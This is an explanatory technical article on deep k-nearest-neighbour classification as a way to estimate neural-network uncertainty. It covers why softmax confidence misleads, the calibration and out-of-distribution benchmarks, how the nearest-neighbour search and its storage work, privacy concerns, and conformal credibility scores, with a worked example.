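# Deep k-nearest neighbours: replacing softmax with training-set lookup to estimate a network's uncertainty

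## Softmax confidence and why it misleads

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. It also outputs a probability for every class. The largest of these is called the softmax confidence, after the function that produces it, and people often use it to judge how far to trust the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons to want such a measure. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detection is uncertain, and an automated diagnosis system should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. But softmax confidence is often high when the answer is wrong, and it can be high for inputs that belong to none of the classes.

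Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel introduced in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), is one response to this problem. It changes how a trained network makes predictions without changing the network itself. The method finds the training examples that the network processes most similarly to the new input, then checks whether their labels support the prediction.

### From an input to a probability

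A network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector of the layer's outputs, called activations, is its representation of the input. In an image classifier, the early representations mostly capture shapes and colours, and the later ones capture parts of objects. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, compare each layer's output to a snapshot of the computation up to that point. By the last layer, the representation is abstract enough for a linear function to separate the classes.

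That linear function yields one score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. Softmax converts the K scores z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. (Papernot and McDaniel's paper misprints the denominator as a sum of the raw scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 that version would give a first "probability" of about 2.5.)

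The scores 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying every score by five, to get 10, 5 and 0, raises the top probability to 0.99. This increase comes only from the scale of the scores, since the classes are in the same order and there is no new information about the input.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give 0.67 again. In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) give an example of two photographs for which this level matters. Their network, trained on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection, gave one photograph a softmax confidence of 1.0 and the other 0.998. It classified the first correctly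 but ranked the true class of the second 27th. The logarithm of the summed exponentials, which depends on the level, was 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second. Two chosen images don't establish how often this happens, but they show that the raw scores can distinguish cases with almost the same softmax confidence.

Softmax also forces the probabilities to sum to one, so an input that fits none of the classes still has a full unit of probability divided among them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of plant-disease classifiers, points to this competition between classes as a possible cause of inflated confidence on foreign inputs.

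### High confidence far from the training data

ReLU networks, a common type, scale up their own scores as inputs move away from the training data, much as the multiplication by five did. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018).

Their argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The space of inputs divides into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Pick an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it travels outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, the score of class k is

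f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the inner product of v_k and x. As α grows, the constants a_k stop mattering, and the gap between the leading class and each of the others widens in proportion to α. The top probability therefore tends to 1, whatever the input depicts.

The theorem covers networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and ordinary pooling. It does not cover transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also requires that no two classes have the same v_k within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, and it holds for all directions x except a set of measure zero. The most important condition in practice is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to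 images.

Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much scaling their networks needed by multiplying random noise by increasing factors until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on the house numbers of SVHN. When they then forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. So, at least for this kind of noise, the high confidence doesn't depend on invalid pixel values.

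In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of terms that decay with the distance between the input and stored training points. Hein and colleagues also prove that when the input is far from all of those points, the network's probabilities approach 1/K for each of the K classes, the least confident output softmax can give. Runaway confidence therefore arises when the scores fed into the softmax do not fall off with distance from the training data, and is not inevitable in softmax classifiers.

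### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous, like a scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and a clearer image would help, but more training data would not. The input may also be unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shirt given to a digit classifier. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and the remedy is to add labelled shirts to the training set or have the classifier decline to answer.

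A single softmax probability does not show whether an input is ambiguous or unlike the training examples. Papernot and McDaniel note that a network may give two labels equal probability in either case. A high probability does not rule out extrapolation either, since the shirt may receive 0.99.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the ambiguous digits come from a generative network that blends its internal codes for two real ones. They measured the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is closely related to softmax confidence. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. Entropy separated the clean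 digits from the ambiguous ones well, but its values for clothing were spread across the whole range and overlapped with those for both kinds of digit.

In a toy problem from the same paper, Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on identical data. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped. In a gap with no training data, the entropy was low for some networks and high for others, so it depended on accidents of the training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that a single probability vector can express only ambiguity, because it is computed as if the learned mapping from inputs to probabilities were correct. Expressing doubt about the mapping itself requires something more, such as the disagreement among several networks.

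Distance from the training data should not replace softmax confidence entirely. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) compared many scores on detecting ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones. Softmax-based scores detected ambiguous inputs well. Scores based on how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data did well on unfamiliar inputs but badly on ambiguous ones.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

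The standard fix for overconfidence addresses a different question, whether the stated probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

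On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by enlarging the scores, which pushes the probabilities of the correct labels closer to one.

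Temperature scaling undoes some of the enlargement. It divides every score by a positive constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Practitioners choose the T that maximises the likelihood of the correct labels on examples kept out of training. A temperature of 5 turns scores of 10, 5 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0, and a confidence of 0.99 back into 0.67. Dividing by a positive constant preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear correction of the scores always preserves the predicted label. The method takes little compute, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

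But T is the same for every input, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test examples come from the same distribution, and the guarantee doesn't hold without that assumption. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the test data became less like the training data. Temperature scaling also doesn't overcome the result on ReLU networks, because for any fixed T, a large enough α brings the confidence back up to 99.9%.

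Calibration also requires only that confidence match accuracy on average. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to distrust.

### How softmax confidence performs in tests

Researchers test whether a score detects unfamiliarity using out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. OOD inputs are commonly called "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not. Two common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

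Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average softmax confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on house numbers, which contain none of its ten classes. The AUROC was a respectable 85%, but the FPR95 was 78%. Softmax confidence did far worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. With each pixel shifted by at most a tenth of its range, average confidence reached 1.00 and AUROC fell to 3%, meaning that the altered images almost always ranked above the genuine ones.

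Softmax confidence detects ordinary unfamiliar images better than the theory suggests. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) observe that it scores between 75% and 99% AUROC across datasets and architectures, and that purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to 5 points. They argue that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. Unfamiliar images tend to lack those features or combine them in odd ways, so they produce weaker activations and lower confidence. When softmax confidence does fail on standard image benchmarks, they find that runaway extrapolation is a smaller cause than overlap, where the last layer gives some unfamiliar images much the same representation as training images. Overlap also matters for any lookup method, because an unfamiliar image represented among the training examples will have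 close neighbours there.

Recent comparisons give similar results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents the following results, taken from an earlier standard benchmark, for networks trained on four image datasets. Each result is averaged over several OOD sources.

| Training data | Softmax confidence: AUROC / FPR95 (%) | With temperature scaling: AUROC / FPR95 (%) |
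|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 / 37.2 | 90.0 / 39.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 / 57.4 | 79.5 / 56.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.4 / 43.2 | 88.0 / 42.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 81.6 / 57.1 | 83.4 / 53.8 |
| Average | 84.4 / 48.7 | 85.2 / 48.1 |

Temperature scaling can change these numbers because, with more than two classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, though it never changes the predicted label. The gain is small, and on CIFAR-10 the FPR95 gets worse. The best method in the comparison, a variant of Park and colleagues' own, averages 87.9% AUROC. They also tested plain softmax confidence on four other ImageNet-1K architectures and measured between 79.8% and 88.1%. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used softmax entropy as the score. They got 80.9% on near inputs and 80.5%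 on far inputs for CIFAR-100, and 83.5% and 91.2% for ImageNet-200.

An average of 84% means that softmax confidence gives the unfamiliar input the higher score in roughly one pair out of six. That makes it useful, but far from reliable enough for a clinic. One reason to keep using it is a finding, cited in *VOLTA* (2026), that many OOD scores which beat softmax confidence are worse at flagging ordinary mistakes on familiar data.

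Benchmark averages also don't show what an individual failure looks like. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes a language model that tags biomarkers in doctors' notes. The tag is right for "ER" in "ER positive breast carcinoma", where it means estrogen receptor. But the model also tagged "ER" as a biomarker in a note about a patient with chest pain "admitted to ER", where it means emergency room. It gave that tag a probability of 0.999, too high for any workable threshold on softmax confidence to catch the error.

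### Classification by nearest neighbours

Plain k-nearest-neighbour classification, an older method, stores all the labelled training examples. To classify a new input, it finds the k examples closest to that input under some measure of distance and predicts their most common label. Unlike softmax, it also provides the examples behind each prediction and their distances from the input.

Pixel distance is a poor way to find neighbours, because two photographs of the same dog can be further apart than a photograph of the dog and one of a similarly lit sofa. A trained network's layers already bring inputs of the same class closer together, so DkNN searches for neighbours among those layers' representations.

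## Finding the nearest training examples inside a network

DkNN starts with a network trained in the usual way. Papernot and McDaniel run every training example through it and save each layer's output with the example's label. This gives one store per layer, containing one vector for each training example.

Classifying a new input then takes four steps:

1. Run the input through the network and keep its representation at every layer.
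2. At each layer, find the k stored representations closest to the input's.
3. Write down the labels of those k examples, repeats included, as one list per layer.
4. Combine the lists into a prediction and a score for how well the training data support it.

Papernot and McDaniel's network for MNIST digits has four layers, and they set k to 75, so the search returns 300 labels for each digit. For a neat 7, the 75 labels from the last layer might all be 7s, while those from the first layer might be a mixture of 7s, 1s and 9s.

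The lists contain the neighbours' labels but not their distances. Every input has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so a photograph of a shirt given to the digit classifier also gets 300 labels. DkNN can flag the shirt only if those labels disagree more than the labels for ordinary digits do.

Papernot and McDaniel credit the idea of explaining a prediction with similar training cases to Caruana and colleagues. In 1999, Caruana's group suggested comparing a case's representation in a single-layer network with those of the training data to find the examples that best explain the prediction. DkNN extends the comparison to every layer and also uses the neighbours' labels to make the prediction.

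### True labels or the network's own predictions

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied DkNN to text classifiers. They describe the stored labels as "the model predictions", whereas Papernot and McDaniel store the training data's true labels. This may only be loose wording, since Wallace and colleagues refer to the labels of the training examples in their introduction.

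The true and predicted labels of the training examples differ only where the network misclassifies an example. Suppose a network classifies a certain style of handwritten 4 as a 9, and the training set contains dozens of these, correctly labelled 4. A new 4 in that style will have them as neighbours. Their predicted labels match the network's wrong answer, so only their true labels reveal the error. Predicted labels have an advantage when annotators have made mistakes, because the network may have classified those examples correctly. For checking a network's answer against its training data, though, true labels seem clearly better, because only they add information from outside the network.

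### Cosine or Euclidean distance

Papernot and McDaniel look for the neighbours with the highest cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, also depends on their lengths:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨u, v⟩

If every vector has length one, the squared Euclidean distance between u and v is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so ranking by distance or by cosine gives the same neighbours. For the neighbours to match, only the stored vectors need to share a length, because the input's length is the same in every comparison.

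Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank stored vectors differently when those vectors have different lengths. For an input at (1, 0) and stored vectors at (4, 0) and (1, 1), cosine similarity ranks (4, 0) first because it points in the same direction as the input. Euclidean distance ranks (1, 1) first because it is 1 away from the input, while (4, 0) is 3 away.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all vectors to length one and then use Euclidean distance, which finds the same neighbours as a cosine search. Their score is the distance to the k-th neighbour and ignores labels. The scaling matters a great deal for this score.

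### How many neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel tried a range of values for k in a grid search and kept the best, 75. Wallace and colleagues also used 75 and found that changing k had little effect on their results. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

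A small k makes the result depend on a few examples, any of which might be odd or mislabelled. With a large k, the neighbours can include more distant examples from other classes. A method that counts labels is also limited by class size. If a class has only 40 training examples and k is 75, at least 35 of an input's neighbours must have other labels at every layer, even if the input is a clear example of that class. So a value of k that suits a balanced set of digits could make every member of a rare class look poorly supported.

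### Which layers

Papernot and McDaniel search all the layers, while Sun and colleagues search only the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, compared layers one at a time. Their method also stores training activations and looks up the nearest ones, but it turns closeness into a variance instead of counting labels. In a four-layer network trained on MNIST, AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose steadily from 91.5% with the first layer to 95.1% with the fourth. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 87.0% to 97.3%. The fourth layer also gave the worst probabilities on familiar data, but a late layer still looks like the sensible default for detecting unfamiliar inputs when only one layer is used.

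Text needs an extra step, because distances only make sense between vectors of the same size, and sentences vary in length. Wallace and colleagues handle this in two ways:

- A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and updates a hidden state as it goes. They take the final hidden state, which has a fixed size.
- A convolutional network produces one vector per position in the sentence. They apply max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature across positions. Three positions with the vectors (1, 5), (4, 2) and (0, 3) become (4, 5).

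Max pooling preserves whether a feature occurred but not where. For the recurrent classifier, the search covers three recurrent layers and two fully connected ones. For the convolutional classifier, it covers the convolutional layer and three fully connected ones. When the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the search covers only the two fully connected layers after the network merges the sentences.

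### When early and late layers disagree

At an early layer, an image's nearest neighbours are images with similar shapes and colours, so a red stop sign may be close to other red signs. By the last layers, its neighbours mostly share its label, even if they look different. Some disagreement among the neighbours' labels is therefore normal. Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among an image's 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, using a dataset of 43 classes of traffic signs. For ordinary images, the count fell from the first layer to the last.

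Deep k-nearest neighbours treats disagreement among the neighbours' labels as a warning. If the network classifies an image of a stop sign as a speed limit, some layer must have moved the image's representation from among the stop signs to among the speed limits. The last layer alone would not reveal this if all 75 neighbours there were speed limits, but the neighbours at earlier layers may still include stop signs. In a traffic-sign experiment, the neighbours of adversarial examples had a wider mix of labels at the lower layers than those of unaltered images.

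The nearest neighbours of a stop-sign image in pixel space, or at the first layer, may be other red objects rather than stop signs. An early layer can therefore disagree with the final answer because it doesn't separate the classes, so disagreement alone doesn't make an input suspicious. An input is suspicious only if it produces more disagreement than correctly labelled familiar inputs usually do, and DkNN needs held-out examples to measure that usual level.

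### Searching the store

The simplest search compares the input with every stored vector. For ImageNet, with 2,048 numbers per vector, this takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per input. The search is exact and runs efficiently on graphics processors, but the computation grows in proportion to both the number of examples and the length of the vectors.

A k-d tree is meant to skip most of the comparisons. It splits the stored points in half along one coordinate, then repeatedly splits each half along another. A search follows the splits down to a small group of points, then backtracks and checks only the branches that could contain something closer. The result is still exact if the backtracking is complete. But a tree over 50,000 points has only about 16 levels, so the route down uses at most 16 of the 512 coordinates in a typical vector. That is too few to rule out many branches, so the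 search ends up checking much of the tree. Wallace and colleagues used a k-d tree despite the loss of speed because they wanted accurate neighbours.

Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar vectors a high chance of landing in the same bucket. The simplest version for cosine similarity draws random planes through the origin and notes which side of each plane a vector falls on. Two vectors separated by an angle θ fall on the same side of one plane with probability 1 − θ/180°. With 16 planes, the pattern of sides serves as the bucket's address. The search repeats this with several independent tables, gathers everything that shares a bucket with the input, and computes exact similarities only for those candidates. (Papernot and McDaniel's scheme is more elaborate, but the principle is the same.)

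A stored vector 20° from the input shares its bucket in any one table with probability (1 − 20/180)^16, or about 15%. With 20 tables, the chance of finding it at least once is about 96%. For a vector 60° away, the chance is only 3%. This hashing reliably finds close neighbours and misses most distant ones, which is fine for a familiar input. But if an unfamiliar input has no close neighbours, the search may miss most of its nearest ones.

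Recent work usually uses Faiss, an open-source library that offers both exact and approximate search, so naming the library is not enough to establish whether a search was exact. Sun and colleagues used its exact index. One of its approximate indexes groups the stored vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the input, often with compressed vectors. Another common approximate method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the input.

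When an approximate search misses a neighbour, it substitutes one further away. At a late layer the substitute will usually have the same label, so the miss may have little effect on a method that counts labels. Near a boundary between classes, or at an early layer, the substitute could easily have a different label. Unless compression makes the distances inexact, a miss can only make the measured distance to the k-th neighbour too large, so a familiar input may look less familiar than it is.

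Finding neighbours is also harder for unfamiliar inputs. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) describes a search that keeps scanning until statistical tests show that it has probably found the right neighbours. When it had to guarantee an exact result, its 99th-percentile query time was 1.09 to 4.86 times the median, depending on the setting. Queries from a different source than the stored vectors had some of the longest delays. Exact search with Faiss took almost the same time for every query. A search with a fixed time limit would presumably lose accuracy on difficult queries instead of taking longer.

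### Memory and time

At four bytes per number, the size of a store is easy to work out:

| Store | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last hidden layer | 50,000 | 512 | 0.1 GB |
| ImageNet, last hidden layer | 1.28 million | 2,048 | 10.5 GB |
| An early layer, MNIST-sized training set | 60,000 | 20,000 | 4.8 GB |

The early layers take the most memory and computation to search. In Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network, the first layer has 12,544 activations and the third has 128, so the first needs 98 times as much memory and, in an exact search, 98 times as many multiplications. Searching every layer of a large modern network trained on millions of images would take far more of both than the last row indicates.

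Searching one layer takes a modest amount of time. Sun and colleagues measured 10.31 milliseconds per ImageNet image with an exact search of the full training set, compared with 7.04 for softmax confidence alone. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) searched the representations of three different networks for the 50 nearest ImageNet training images, and reports 20.54 milliseconds per image with Faiss and 49.54 with a plain PyTorch implementation. These times exclude computing the representations. The stored vectors took up 10.5 GB, but the Faiss search used about three times that much graphics memory at its peak.

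Approximate search scales further. *VL-SAM-v3* (2026), an object detector with a memory of 10.83 million entries, handles about 400 searches a second with a compressed Faiss index, though its memory bank occupies 64 GiB. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) found that with an HNSW index, the network's own computation took most of the time, not the search. When Bergna and colleagues increased their store for MNIST from 10 points to 55,000, inference time rose only from 7.5 to 20 seconds. Setup, which is done only once, went from 2.7 seconds to 455. Search time also depends on the library and its settings. In *Fast and Scalable Gene Embedding Search* (2025), two Faiss configurations took 0.3 and 0.12 seconds, and the ScaNN library took 2.1.

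Memory is therefore the harder problem, and Bergna and colleagues name it as their method's main limitation. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) halves the memory needed by storing each number in two bytes instead of four. It also tests a variant that searches only the examples of the predicted class, which added less than 5% to the running time on a subset of ImageNet. Bergna and colleagues replace groups of similar activations with their averages. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match, and detected unfamiliar images about as well as before, with no measurable extra time. Keeping 1% would shrink the 10.5 GB to about 0.1 GB.

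The last result may not carry over to DkNN. Sun and colleagues' method uses only a distance, which changes little when fewer examples are sampled from the same region. DkNN uses the neighbours' labels, and a 1% sample leaves about 13 images per ImageNet class, so a list of 75 neighbours must include other classes.

Storage can grow quickly in more radical designs. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) replace a network's weight matrices with stored pairs of vectors and add new pairs at every training step. They call the growth in memory and computation "generally prohibitive", and try a version that adds a pair only when an input differs enough from those already stored. DkNN needs less memory and computation because it stores each example once, after training. A similar filter might help it too, since thousands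 of nearly identical examples add little to a vote among 75 neighbours.

### Keeping the training data at deployment

An organisation can normally share a trained network's weights without sharing the training data. With DkNN, it must also share the training examples' representations and labels, as well as the original examples if users are to see the neighbours. A hospital that shares a DkNN diagnostic classifier with another hospital would therefore also share a record derived from each patient in the training data.

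Storing representations instead of images protects privacy only to a limited extent. Early layers retain much of the detail in an image, so someone with both the network and the stored representations may be able to reconstruct a rough version of it. Checking whether a particular image was in the training set is simpler. A network without randomness at test time gives identical inputs identical representations, so a stored example submitted as a query has a neighbour at distance zero. If the system reports distances, anyone who already has a person's scan can check whether it was used for training, and if the classifier was trained on patients with a particular disease, this reveals a diagnosis. Reporting only a coarse score would make the check harder. Storing averages over groups of examples, or only a small sample of them, would expose fewer individuals.

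Deletion is easier in one respect, because an operator can immediately remove a person's entry from the store so that it no longer appears as a neighbour. But the weights still reflect that person's data, and removing its influence may require retraining. Retraining changes the representations, so the operator must then rebuild the store by running all the training examples through the new network, which means keeping the original data as well.

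## Turning neighbours' labels into credibility and prediction sets

The lookup produces k labels per layer, which DkNN turns into a prediction and a score. A simple summary of these labels is conformity, the share of an input's neighbours that carry the predicted label. To judge whether that share is normal, Papernot and McDaniel use conformal prediction, a general method for converting scores into p-values or sets of labels. They compare each input with labelled examples held out of training.

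### From counts to p-values

The nonconformity of an input x with a candidate label j is the number of its neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

Here Ω_λ is the list of neighbours' labels from layer λ. With four layers and 75 neighbours at each, the score runs from 0, when every neighbour has label j, to 300, when none does.

The comparison examples form the calibration set. Papernot and McDaniel took 750 examples from the test data for MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for the traffic signs, and left them out of the evaluation. They compute each calibration example's nonconformity with its true label. The empirical p-value of a candidate label is then the share of calibration examples that have at least as many dissenting neighbours:

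p_j(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration scores)

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility. DkNN confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

A label with fewer dissenting neighbours never has a smaller p-value, so apart from ties, the predicted label is the most common one across all the layers' lists of k neighbours. The calibration set determines the credibility and the DkNN confidence, but has almost no influence on which label is predicted.

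### A worked example

In this example, DkNN uses a network with two layers, k = 5, and ten calibration examples with scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It receives two photographs, A and B.

| | Photo A | Photo B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at layer 1 | 4 cat, 1 dog | 2 cat, 3 dog |
| Neighbours at layer 2 | 5 cat | 4 cat, 1 dog |
| Nonconformity of "cat" | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Nonconformity of "dog" | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
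| p-value of "cat" | 7/10 = 0.7 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| p-value of "dog" | 0/10 = 0 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Credibility | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| DkNN confidence | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

DkNN predicts "cat" for both photos. Photo A's credibility of 0.7 means that seven of the ten calibration examples had at least as many dissenting neighbours, so its support is fairly typical. Its DkNN confidence of 1 means that "dog" has less support than the true label of every calibration example. For photo B, only three calibration examples had support as weak as that for "cat", and two had support as weak as that for "dog", so the calibration set gives little reason to rule out "dog".

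Unlike softmax probabilities, the p-values do not have to sum to one, so every label can have a low p-value at once. For example, if an input's ten neighbours have ten different labels, each of those labels has a nonconformity of 9 and a p-value of 0. The credibility is correctly 0, but the DkNN confidence is 1. DkNN confidence shows only how little support the second-ranked label has, so it can be high even when the top-ranked label has little support too.

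Papernot and McDaniel found that DkNN confidence was high on a large majority of inputs. This is to be expected, because each neighbour's label differs from at least one of any two candidate labels, so the nonconformity scores of the top two candidates add up to at least the total number of neighbours. On MNIST, this means that at least 150 of the 300 neighbours have a different label from the runner-up. If few calibration digits have a score that high, the runner-up's p-value is close to zero whatever the input is, and confidence is therefore high. Papernot and McDaniel concentrate on credibility, which varies much more.

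Low credibility, like an even split of softmax probability, can mean either that an input is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar. If a digit's 300 neighbours are half 1s and half 7s, 150 of them have a different label whichever of the two is chosen, so its credibility could be as low as that of a photograph of a shirt. The neighbours' labels may still help a person tell the two cases apart, because an ambiguous digit should have mostly two labels among its neighbours, while a shirt might have many.

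### Prediction sets and the conformal guarantee

A user can choose an error rate ε and keep every label whose p-value is above it, instead of choosing one label. With ε = 0.1, the prediction set for photo A is {cat} and the set for photo B is {cat, dog}. Raising ε to 0.25 reduces photo B's set to {cat}, and at 0.3 the set becomes empty. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* defines credibility as the smallest error rate at which no label remains. DkNN confidence is the largest value of 1 − ε at which at most one label remains.

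Conformal prediction guarantees that such sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Under this condition, the new example's score with its true label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all the scores. A 95% set leaves out the true label only if that score is among the worst 5%, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

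The proof does not depend on how the score works. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, note that the method works with any predictor, including nearest neighbours. The score does affect the size of the sets, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. A random number would be a valid score, but a 95% set would then contain about 95% of all the labels.

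The exact guarantee requires a slightly different p-value from DkNN's. If c of the n calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, the standard formula is

p = (c + 1) / (n + 1)

The added one stands for the new example itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) uses this version in a related method for language models, but Papernot and McDaniel use c/n. The difference matters when there are few calibration examples. If n is 10 and there are no ties, the new example has the largest of the eleven scores with probability 1/11. DkNN then gives the true label a p-value of 0, so its nominal 95% sets miss the true label 9.1% of the time instead of 5%. The standard p-value can't fall below 1/11, so a 95% set includes every label, which makes it uninformative but means it never misses the true one. With 750 calibration examples the omission hardly matters, because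 DkNN's error rate is at most 38/751, or 5.06%.

The calibration set must also be representative of new inputs. Vellore and Jha warn against removing the examples that the network misclassifies. If the scores of 6 and 8 in the worked example came from such mistakes, removing them would cut the p-value of "cat" for photo B from 0.3 to 0.125. New inputs would still include difficult ones, so the prediction sets would leave out the true label too often. Calibrating on the training examples would cause a similar problem, because the network fits them unusually well.

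Even with a fair sample, the guarantee is an average over inputs. If a fifth of the inputs are hard, a method with 90% coverage could include the true label for every easy input but only half of the hard ones. So a doctor can't conclude that the set for a particular patient has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 750 calibration examples and a 95% target, the coverage a user gets will typically be within a percentage point or so of the target. The guarantee doesn't apply if the new inputs come from a different source, such as another scanner or another group of patients.

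### Why credibility is not the probability of being right

The ranking argument also explains how credibility behaves on ordinary inputs. If no scores tie, the true label's p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is 0.1 or less for about a tenth of ordinary inputs and below 0.5 for about half. This is true however accurate the network is, because the p-value only ranks an input against other ordinary inputs.

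Ties raise the p-values, and they are common because DkNN's scores are whole numbers and, on an easy task, many examples have no dissenting neighbours. In the worked example, an input with a score of 0 has a p-value of 1, and a single dissenting neighbour lowers it to 0.7, with no possible values in between.

Credibility is the largest p-value among the labels, so it is at least as large as the true label's p-value. A cut-off of 0.1 may therefore reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs. If a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and no scores tie, the cut-off rejects between 9% and 10% of them, and errors account for at most one percentage point of that. At least nine in ten of the rejected predictions are therefore correct, despite having a credibility of 0.1 or less.

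A wrong prediction can also have quite high credibility. Vellore and Jha tested a small language model, BERT-tiny, on BoolQ, a set of questions with true-or-false answers. Their nonconformity score uses distances instead of counts, but they define credibility the same way. The model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", so its accuracy on them was 26.8%. The average credibility across all 1,237 was 0.576, not far below the 0.645 for questions whose answer was "true".

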